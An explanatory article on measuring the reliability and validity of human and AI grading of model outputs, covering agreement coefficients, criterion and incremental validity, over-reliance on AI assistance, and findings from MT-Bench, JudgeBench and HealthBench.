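# Reliability and validity of human and AI-assisted grading of model outputs

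## What reliability, criterion validity and incremental validity mean for graders

People and AI systems grade the outputs of AI models by deciding whether an answer is right, which of two replies is better, or how many points a report deserves. Developers use the grades to compare models, train them and judge whether they are safe to release. A program can check a sum, but it can't check a medical explanation or a legal memo so easily. Any flaw in how those outputs are graded directly affects decisions based on the grades. The concepts for examining such grades come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, where examiners have long disagreed about essays and clinicians about diagnoses.

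Suppose someone who takes lithium asks a language model whether ibuprofen is also safe to take, and the model replies that the two drugs do not interact. Two people grade the answer and both pass it. An AI grader, which is a language model used to grade outputs (also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder"), fails it. A pharmacist has already marked the answer wrong because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels, but none of the graders has seen that verdict. The two people agree with each other, which concerns reliability, but their grades contradict the pharmacist's verdict, which concerns criterion validity. They might have changed their minds if they had seen the AI grader's verdict before deciding, and incremental validity concerns how much such help improves grades. Each property has to be calculated over many outputs, because a single answer can't establish any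 of them.

### Reliability

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different graders give the same output the same grade. Within-rater reliability is the degree to which one grader gives the same output the same grade twice. To measure within-rater reliability in a person, a researcher mixes some graded outputs back into the queue after the person has had time to forget them. With an AI grader, the researcher runs the grader again on the same outputs, though Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that repeated runs under one prompt measure only the randomness of text generation. Testing whether the grade depends on the wording of the instructions requires runs under several wordings. A language model that always picks its most likely next word can reproduce its grades exactly, including the wrong ones.

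The simplest coefficient, percent agreement, is the number of outputs on which two graders give the same grade, divided by the number that both graded. It is easy to understand and belongs in every report of grading. On its own, though, it makes graders look more reliable than they are when one grade is much more common than the other. In a text annotation example from Artstein, about 200 of over 19,000 tokens (words and symbols) belong to passages that rename a gene. Two annotators who each mark 200 tokens, with none in common, still agree on about 98% of the tokens.

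Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by handing out grades at random, each at their own usual rate:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Kappa is just below zero for the two annotators with nothing in common.

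Take 100 outputs that two graders, A and B, each pass or fail:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90. Each grader passes 90 outputs, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement (Pe) 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If the graders had both passed 45 outputs, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, with each passing 5 of them, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but Pe would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

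Some statisticians count this sensitivity as a defect, since kappa falls when nearly every output in a batch passes, however careful the graders are. But the low value is informative here. At least one grader failed 15 of the outputs, and both failed only 5 of those. Someone who employs graders to catch bad outputs should care more about 5 in 15 than about 90 in 100. Kappa can also be distorted upward. If one grader is much stricter than the other, their different pass rates lower Pe, and the same raw agreement yields a higher kappa. Printing the whole table next to the coefficient lets a reader spot either effect.

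In its original form kappa handles exactly two graders and unordered categories. Later variants stretch it: weighted kappa penalises large disagreements on an ordered scale more than small ones, and Fleiss's kappa takes more than two graders. A more general coefficient is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds from disagreement instead of agreement:

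α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha as a standard because it accepts any number of graders, any level of measurement and missing grades. Missing grades are normal when many contractors each see a small part of the data. What counts as disagreement depends on the scale. With pass/fail grades, every mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a software package that computes the coefficient, uses squared differences, so a 7 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 3 against an 8 counts as 25. Do is the average over pairs of scores for the same output, and De is the average over pairs from anywhere in the data. In the example of the 100 outputs, Do is 0.10 and De, the chance that two grades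 drawn at random from all 200 differ, is 0.181. Alpha is therefore 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Under a stricter convention from content analysis, researchers discount conclusions when the value is below 0.67 and treat them as tentative when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. These cutoffs are rules of thumb that don't account for the consequences of a wrong grade.

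For scores on a scale, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is equivalent to reliability as classical test theory defines it. That theory treats each observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variance further. Some of it comes from real differences between the outputs, some from graders being strict or lenient across the board, and the rest from graders reacting differently to particular outputs, mixed with plain noise. Writing these as V(output), V(grader) and V(rest), the coefficients for a single grader are:

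Agreement ICC = V(output) / (V(output) + V(grader) + V(rest))

Consistency ICC = V(output) / (V(output) + V(rest))

If the final score is an average over k graders, divide V(grader) and V(rest) by k. For example, if the variance between outputs is 4, V(grader) is 1 and V(rest) is 2, a single grader has an agreement ICC of 4/7 = 0.57 and a consistency ICC of 4/6 = 0.67. Averaging three graders raises these to 0.80 and 0.86.

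The same data set gives four quite different figures, which suit different uses. As ten Hove and colleagues explain, a score that must clear a fixed pass mark needs the agreement ICC, because a strict grader will fail outputs that a lenient one passes. A ranking needs the consistency ICC, since a grader who takes a point off every output doesn't change the order. This holds only if the same people grade every output. When graders see different outputs, one model's answers may go to stricter graders, and part of V(grader) becomes error again. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC as a sign of systematic differences between graders. A reported "ICC = 0.80" is close to uninterpretable unless the form of ICC is given. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients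 for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used.

All of these coefficients also depend on the batch. If the graders from the last example score outputs of nearly equal quality, so that V(output) falls from 4 to 1, the single-grader agreement ICC drops from 0.57 to 0.25 although the graders have not changed. KR-20, which measures whether the items of a checklist rise and fall together, is attractive because it needs no answer key, but Zhu shows that a flawed grader can get the same value as a perfect one. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked constructed science answers against ten-item checklists, its KR-20 was 0.522, and the error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523. In simulation, changing the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the grader's error rate stayed the same.

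### Criterion validity

A criterion is an independent measure of the quality the grades should capture, such as a pharmacist's verdict, a set of tests that a program must pass, or the known solution to a mathematical problem. An answer key is a stored set of such answers, tests or labels. Criterion validity is how closely grades match the criterion. Psychometricians call it concurrent validity when the criterion is measured at about the same time as the grade, as when a specialist marks the same answers in the same week, and predictive validity when the criterion is measured later. For example, a reviewer's grades for code have predictive validity if code with higher grades later fails less often in use.

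A held-out criterion meets two further conditions. Nobody shows it to the graders or to any AI system that assists them, and nobody uses the assistant under test to make it. Graders who can see the key may copy it. If the assistant helped to write the key, its mistakes sit in the key too, and a grader who repeats them looks accurate. (Keys made with every precaution can still contain errors, which then count against graders who were right.)

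Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, ranks agreement between graders as stronger evidence than one grader's stability, and correspondence with a trusted standard as stronger than either. He still recommends agreement as the working measure because trusted standards are rare, and where one exists there is little reason to use graders, except to test them on a small sample. AI grading relies on that exception, since researchers test graders on outputs with a known verdict and then use them on outputs without one. This is safe only to the extent that the two sets of outputs are alike, and questions with checkable answers may well be easier to grade.

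For pass/fail grades, four figures describe the match with the criterion:

- Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the grader gets right.
- Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the grader passes.
- Specificity is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails.
- The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, or 1 minus specificity.

These definitions treat "good" as the positive finding. When reviewers search for bugs, a bug is the positive finding and sensitivity is the share of bugs they catch, so readers have to check which convention a study uses.

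Suppose that 80 of the 100 outputs in the earlier example are good and 20 are bad, and that the 90 outputs grader A passed were 78 good ones and 12 bad ones. A's accuracy is then (78 + 8) / 100 = 0.86 and sensitivity is 78/80 = 0.975, but specificity is only 8/20 = 0.40, which means A passed 60% of the bad outputs. The accuracy of 0.86 is also only slightly better than the 0.80 a grader would get by passing every output.

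For numerical scores, the usual measure of criterion validity is the correlation between the grades and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by a constant shift, so a grader who adds two points to every score can still correlate perfectly. Zhu's data show a milder version of this problem. On the 180 answers for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts, its totals correlated at 0.921 with the true totals, and its pass/fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time at pass marks from four to seven items. But almost all its errors were lenient. It credited 10.4% of the checklist items that an answer lacked and refused only 0.1% of those the answer contained, which raised its totals by about half an item per answer, a bias that the correlation alone does not reveal. The test covers one small model on artificial answers, and it lost all the answers to two of the fifteen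 questions because the output was unreadable, so these rates may not carry over to other graders.

### How reliability limits validity, and why agreement does not prove it

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, and classical test theory turns the idea into a formula. Let X be the grades and Y the criterion scores, with reliabilities Rx and Ry. Suppose that the random errors in X have nothing to do with the errors in Y or with the true scores. Noise then adds nothing to the covariance of X and Y, on average, but it does enlarge the variance of each, and the correlation shrinks:

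r(X, Y) = r(Tx, Ty) × √(Rx × Ry)

By the attenuation formula, the observed validity cannot exceed √(Rx × Ry), because the correlation between the true scores cannot exceed 1. With a grader reliability of 0.64 and a criterion reliability of 0.81, the ceiling is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a study with those reliabilities observes a correlation of 0.65, the estimated correlation between the true scores is 0.65 / 0.72, or about 0.90, so the main improvement needed is more graders. The average of four such graders has a reliability of about 0.88, which raises the ceiling to 0.84.

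The assumption that errors are unrelated is easy to violate. If the same people produce the grades and the criterion, or if one AI system influences both, their errors are correlated, and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling even if the grades are no more accurate. This is another reason to use a held-out criterion.

The formula sets no lower limit on validity, and even perfectly reliable graders can have a validity of zero. Graders A and B gave different pass/fail grades to 10 of 100 outputs, so exactly one of them was right on each of those 10. On the other 90, they were either both right or both wrong. Their agreement of 0.90 is therefore compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 0.05 (both wrong on all 90) to 0.95 (both right on all 90).

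Graders who share a source of error tend to make the same mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows measurement theory in distinguishing random error, which lowers reliability, from systematic error, which lowers validity. Despite its name, an output's "true score" in this theory is the average score it would get if it were regraded endlessly, which may not be the score it deserves. If every grader in the pool favors long, confident answers, that preference becomes part of the "true" score and raises reliability. Similarly, the two people who passed the lithium answer may have agreed because neither knew much about lithium.

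Shared error matters most when human grades serve as the criterion for AI graders. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that most validation of AI graders has worked this way, even though the human grades may themselves be invalid. Their example is SummEval, a collection of text summaries with human ratings. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later papers that tested AI graders against those ratings gave the graders different definitions of fluency, or none, used other scales, and had them judge summaries singly or in pairs, so it is hard to say what the resulting correlations measure. Even a well-run comparison shows only that an AI grader grades similarly to a human panel. Checking whether the panel is right requires a criterion independent of both.

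### Incremental validity

A new test can be valid but useless to someone who already has a better one. Psychometricians therefore measure incremental validity, which is how much a new measure improves prediction of the criterion beyond the existing measures. They fit one regression with the existing measures and another that adds the new one, then take the difference in R², the share of the criterion's variance that a regression explains.

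Suppose human grades correlate at 0.6 with the criterion, AI grades correlate at 0.7 with it, and the two sets of grades correlate at 0.8 with each other. Human grades alone explain 0.36 of the variance in the criterion, AI grades alone explain 0.49, and both together explain 0.494. Adding AI grades to human grades therefore gains 0.134, but adding human grades to AI grades gains only 0.004, because the AI grades already contain most of the predictive information in the human grades. If the two sets correlated at only 0.3, together they would explain 0.66 of the variance, and human grades would add 0.17 to what AI grades explain alone.

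In practice few people combine grades by regression. An assisted grader, a person who sees help from an AI system before giving a grade, does the combining in their head and may do it badly. What the regression shows to be available, the person may fail to use. For assisted graders incremental validity is therefore best stated as a difference in accuracy against a held-out criterion, and there are two differences to compute:

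Gain over unassisted grading = assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy

Gain over the AI alone = assisted accuracy − AI-alone baseline

The AI-alone baseline is the accuracy reached by taking the AI system's own verdict with no human involved. Say that people reach 0.70 unaided and 0.80 with the assistant, while the assistant alone reaches 0.85. The assistance has improved human grading by 10 points, which matters to an organisation that will have people do the grading in any case and is deciding whether to buy them the tool. The human has also made the AI's verdicts worse by 5 points, which matters to an organisation deciding whether to keep people in the process. Both statements are true of the same data. A study that reports only the 10 points leaves open whether the graders exercised any judgment, because people who copied the assistant every time would have gained 15. (The comparison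 also presupposes that the assisted and unassisted groups, and the outputs they grade, are comparable.)

Complementarity means that the combination is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Both differences must be positive, and in this example the second is negative.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To see where the 5 points went, split the outputs by whether the assistant was right:

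| Correct verdicts | Assistant right (85 outputs) | Assistant wrong (15 outputs) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unassisted | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| People assisted | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| AI alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, so that accuracy on those outputs falls below the unassisted level. Here it falls from 7 in 15 to 3 in 15. The comparison with unassisted graders is essential because outputs the assistant gets wrong may also be hard for people. Assisted graders got 12 of these 15 wrong, but they would have got 8 wrong without help, so the assistance caused only the other 4 errors.

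Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the assistant when it is right. The assistant was right on 85 outputs, and the assisted graders were right on 77 of those, so under-reliance led to 8 errors. The graders' gain over the AI alone is the number of outputs they got right when the assistant was wrong minus the number they got wrong when it was right, or 3 − 8 = −5. With 3 corrections, they could have overruled the assistant wrongly at most twice and still done better than the AI alone.

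Agreement between graders doesn't show any of this. People who have all read the same advice tend to agree more, whether or not the advice is sound, so assistance can raise kappa while accuracy stays the same or falls. Overall assisted accuracy also hides the pattern, because a total of 80 could equally have come from 70 correct verdicts where the assistant was right and 10 where it was wrong. Those graders would not be over-reliant, since they beat the unassisted 7 in 15, and they would do better to trust the assistant more. The graders in the table lose more outputs by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice, but if they were simply told to trust the assistant more, they would lose some of the 3 outputs they still grade correctly when it is wrong.

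## MT-Bench: pairwise preferences and agreement between human and AI graders

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) makes the best-known case for replacing human graders with AI graders. GPT-4 and human graders chose which answer they preferred from the same pairs of chatbot answers, and GPT-4 agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. The models are long out of date, but the argument still matters because few researchers repeat the comparison for their own AI graders. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an AI grader explicitly checked it against human judgment.

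### Who voted, and what happened to ties

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation. A grader reads the question and two unlabelled answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The 58 human graders were mostly graduate students. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes.

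Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website from the same researchers, ask their own questions. They read answers from two unnamed models, vote, and only then learn which models they were. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers compared AI graders with a random 3,000 of them. Visitors judged only their own conversations, so the Arena data can't be used to measure how often people agree with each other.

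The researchers showed each pair to the AI grader twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and credited a win only if it chose the same answer both times. If it switched, they recorded a tie. They then calculated percent agreement between randomly chosen graders, both with and without the ties:

| Who is compared | Ties included (guessing = 33%) | Ties excluded (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
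| Two people, MT-Bench first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor, Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a visitor, Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and a visitor, Arena | 53% | 84% |

The well-known "over 80%" figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. This removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably the closest calls. Excluding ties also hides differences between AI graders. On the Arena data, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 trail GPT-4 by about ten points with ties included but by only three or four without them, because those two models named a consistent winner much less often.

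Agreement rates also depend on which models are being compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of non-tied votes when the two models were close in quality and on nearly 100% when one was far better. A developer comparing two versions of the same model can expect agreement near the low end of that range, even when the average is higher.

### The argument for letting AI graders stand in for people

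People disagree about which answer is better, so it would be unfair to expect an AI grader to agree with a person more often than another person does. If an organisation can replace one of its human graders with an AI grader without lowering agreement, it seems to lose nothing, and it saves a lot of money.

If every pair has a better answer and graders make their mistakes independently, the agreement rates imply that GPT-4 was a better grader than the graduate students. Under these assumptions, two people who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 0.81 implies that p is about 0.89. An AI grader that is right with probability q agrees with a person with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so agreement of 0.85 implies that q is about 0.94.

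Agreement between pairs of people can also be a misleadingly low bar. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, while an AI grader that votes A matches two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore worked out a ceiling. On the first MT-Bench questions, a grader that always sided with the human majority would match an individual person 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% and 66% leave it some way below both. (The ceiling is a little too high, since each person's own vote helps to form the majority.)

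### Two stricter versions of the test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the argument into a statistical procedure. It needs a panel of at least three people and no answer key:

1. Remove one person from the panel.
2. For each item that this person graded, measure how well their grade matches the grades of the remaining people, and do the same for the AI grader. With categories such as "A is better", the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same grade.
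3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI grader does at least as well as the removed person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI grader. Equal matches count toward both shares.
4. Test whether the AI grader's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of the AI grader, so it is larger when the people are expensive experts.
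5. Repeat this for every person on the panel, with a correction for running several tests. The AI grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the AI grader matches the rest of the panel better than the removed person on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The AI grader does at least as well as the person on 85 items, a share of 0.85, and the person does at least as well as the AI grader on 90, a share of 0.90. With ε at 0.1, the AI grader's share has to exceed 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80. It does, but 100 items are too few to rule out luck. The same proportions on 1,000 items would be enough.

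Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use kappa instead. Three experts scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and 54 language models did the same task. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models cleared that bar. The researchers then averaged each model's kappa with the three people and compared it with the mean kappa between the people, which was 0.801:

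z = (mean κ between AI and people − mean κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if its z lies between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Another four had a z above 1, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and acknowledge that they could be either grading better or oversimplifying.

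The cutoffs are imprecise because the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three people. The published z-scores also don't quite fit a human mean of 0.801. A Qwen model with a kappa of 0.780 gets a z of −0.04, which would put the human mean in that comparison near 0.78. A bigger limitation is that both the people and the models had the reference answer. A model that passes can compare an answer with a key much as people do, which is much easier than spotting an error without one.

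### What happens when graders share mistakes

The calculation that favoured GPT-4 depends on graders making mistakes independently, but graders who share a bias tend to make the same mistakes, which count as agreement. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, a long, confident answer fools every person on the panel. A perfect grader would disagree with the panel on those pairs, so it would agree with them at most 80% of the time, less than the 81% that people reach with each other. The alternative annotator test and the kappa comparison have the same weakness because both use the human panel as the standard.

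The MT-Bench data also include some assisted grading, which raises the same problem. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people to judge better. But with no criterion to check the new votes against, fluent explanations could just as well have led some people to replace good votes with worse ones.

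Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how much agreement on MT-Bench is available to a grader that understands nothing. They trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. On 2,575 pairs it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes, where guessing would give 50%. Two people who agree 81% of the time are 31 points above guessing but only about 14 points above this predictor. (The figures cover different subsets of the votes, so the gap is approximate.)

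Chen and colleagues leave open whether the voters just liked longer answers. In MT-Bench the longer answer may often have been better, since weak models such as LLaMA-13B could give curt or repetitive replies. Still, anyone who reports an agreement rate should also report a surface predictor's score on the same pairs. Test designers can also make surface features less useful for prediction. On RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three different styles, the same predictor scored only 54.7%.

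AI graders also favour superficial features, such as the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues tested for this position bias by generating two similar answers with the same model and swapping their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The bias almost disappeared when one answer came from a much weaker model.

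To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. The evidence of self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people gave them, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

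These figures describe models from 2023, and newer graders may no longer show some of these biases. Chen and colleagues cite a recent audit of 21 AI graders, covering roughly 541,000 judgments, that found negligible length bias. Grading each pair in both orders is still a sensible precaution, though it doubles the number of judgments needed.

### Stable graders that miss real changes

A grader without these biases would keep its verdict when only the packaging of an answer changes. It would also need to change its verdict when the quality changes, which researchers have tested much less often. Chen and colleagues define a measure for each:

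S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the quality being graded

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that alters that quality

A grader that passes everything has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. High stability therefore provides no evidence of sensitivity.

The researchers tested whether seven AI graders could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Harmless edits changed the format, register or order of clauses. Other edits made the claim overreach, for instance by extending a result from one basin to all basins or by deleting a "may". Three people judged whether the second version claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which version had been edited. The researchers kept only the edits whose effect a majority confirmed, 246 that altered the claim and 96 that did not. Each AI grader gave a numerical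 score, and the researchers set its cutoff so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

S averaged 0.945. R averaged 0.319, so the graders missed about two-thirds of the real changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R (0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the lowest (0.093). Graders noticed more often when a claim covered more cases (0.383) than when it sounded more certain (0.262), and they caught the removal of a hedge only 21% of the time.

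Most of the seven are small, cheap models, and a looser cutoff would raise R but lower S. The test also covers only one quality in scientific prose, so the numbers don't apply directly to chat answers like those in MT-Bench. The stability figure excludes both kinds of edit that added length, because the three people could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

Repeating the same grading task is an even weaker check. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. The people's own scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so noise in the human scores can't explain the models' low correlations.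 LLaMA-3-8B was also lenient, by 23 points on average. The repeat scores alone could not have shown that these two models were poor graders. Both are old models, and they were grading the output of an even older one, GPT-2. Stronger graders may do far better.

More sophisticated statistics can mislead in the same way. Besides KR-20, Zhu examined two coefficients from test theory that look like the probability of a correct pass/fail decision. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how noisy they are. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the items on a checklist as a sample from a larger pool, so it counts as error any variation due to which items happened to be chosen. With a pass mark of five items out of ten, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the right decision for 92.8% of the answers. Its dependability index was 0.600 and its Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.812. Error-free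 verdicts on the same answers scored 0.543 and 0.781, so a perfect grader would have looked worse than Haiku on both coefficients. Zhu advises researchers to calculate any such coefficient on the correct verdicts as well, which they need anyway to measure how often a grader is right.

### When one of the two answers is demonstrably right

For factual, coding and mathematical questions, researchers can build pairs in which one answer is known to be correct, so they can score graders without relying on anyone's vote. *JudgeBench* (2024) consists of difficult pairs of this kind. When prompted to write its own answer before grading, GPT-4o scored 56.57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-4o was a standard AI grader at the time.

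A wrong answer can mislead an AI grader. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. In one case it repeated the error it had just read, even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. Telling it to solve each problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation, then giving it that solution as a reference for grading, cut them to 3.

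A grader can also look for evidence outside the model. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI graders a web search tool that checks an answer fact by fact and a tool that runs code. They tested the system on three new sets of pairs:

- In the factual set, the researchers inserted errors into one of two long answers. With a one-line prompt, GPT-4o picked the sound answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A more detailed prompt reached 78% without any tools, and adding the tools raised that only to 80%.
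- In the coding set, a correct solution to a competition problem competed with a GPT-4 solution that had failed. AI graders without tools chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. With the detailed prompt, tools raised the rate from 38% to 72%.
- In the mathematics set, graders with tools were right about 56% of the time and lost to the detailed prompt without tools. The set contained only problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, so graders built on GPT-4o were bound to struggle.

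In the coding results, the failed programs all came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the graders, most of them GPT-4 models, favoured code that resembled their own. Running the programs gave the graders evidence unrelated to style. But on easy coding problems, where graders were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

On the factual set, non-expert human graders chose the correct answer in 76.8% of the pairs for which they named a winner, less often than the best AI graders with tools did. If AI graders had been scored on agreement with these people, they would have lost credit whenever they caught an error the people missed.

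Even where an answer key exists, accuracy can be measured largely by agreement among the graders. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models 600 answers to very hard exam questions, together with the correct solutions, and report that the models classified 96.5% of the answers correctly. But for 553 of the 600, the "true" label was the verdict of at least 90% of the AI grader setups under test. The researchers settled only the other 47 by hand. All the setups agreed on 429 of the 553, so none could be marked wrong on those answers.

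### When human preference is the criterion

These objections don't apply if a grade is meant to predict what people like. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can misjudge a fact, but they can't be wrong about which of two poems they enjoyed more. For humour, tone or style, their votes are the criterion, so an AI grader that predicts them well is valid. MT-Bench votes are harder to use this way because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. A high agreement rate therefore can't show which of these qualities the AI grader is detecting.

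Recent models seem to be good at predicting average opinion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models rate how positive or toxic a sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the results with the average rating from 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Over a set of sentences, the AI average was typically within 0.11 points of the human average. The typical error for individual sentences was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and more than 0.5 in most toxicity setups. An AI grader is therefore safer for estimating how toxic a model's output sounds overall than for deciding whether to block a single sentence.

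The choice of human graders also matters, since their opinion is now the standard. Graders in this study agreed less about toxicity (alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86). With that much disagreement, a panel of graduate students may give a different average from the people who will use the product, and an AI grader that matches the students perfectly will reproduce the difference.

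## HealthBench and GDPval: expert grading of open-ended work

Few graduate students could judge a treatment plan or a set of accounts, even though they can say which chatbot reply they prefer. In 2025 OpenAI published two evaluations that rely on experts. HealthBench covers replies to health questions, and GDPval covers documents, spreadsheets and other professional work. Neither has an answer key, so when two experts disagree, the data don't show which of them is right.

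### HealthBench: physicians write the rubric and an AI grader applies it

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer. A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, put the typical rubric at about 13 criteria. Each criterion describes something a reply might contain and carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and dangers. An AI grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score follows by arithmetic:

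Score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

For the earlier question about lithium and ibuprofen, a physician might assign 8 points to a warning that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, 5 to advice to ask a doctor about another painkiller, 3 to a list of the signs of lithium poisoning, and −9 to a claim that the drugs do not interact. A reply with the warning and the advice scores 13/16, or 0.81. A reply that denies the interaction but lists the signs scores (3 − 9)/16, or −0.38. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

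The rubric contains the medical knowledge, so the AI grader mostly has to recognise whether a reply makes a stated point. OpenAI's researchers tested whether it can using 34 "consensus criteria", general requirements that physicians had agreed on. Physicians and GPT-4.1 each recorded whether model replies met these criteria. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other.

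Physicians agree only moderately, even on yes-or-no criteria. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, pairs of physicians who applied the Japanese version to the same replies agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed the original data and found that 81.8% of the variance in disagreement lay at the level of the individual case. Neither the identity of the physician nor the rubric explained much, so replacing a few strict physicians or polishing the wording would probably not help much. Disagreement peaked for replies of middling quality. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the case lacked information that could have resolved the question, but real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. These patterns each explained only about 3% of the variance.

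Medical studies often report such comparisons as macro F1. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the grader finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If replies meet 80% of the criteria, a grader that always answers "met" has 80% agreement but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

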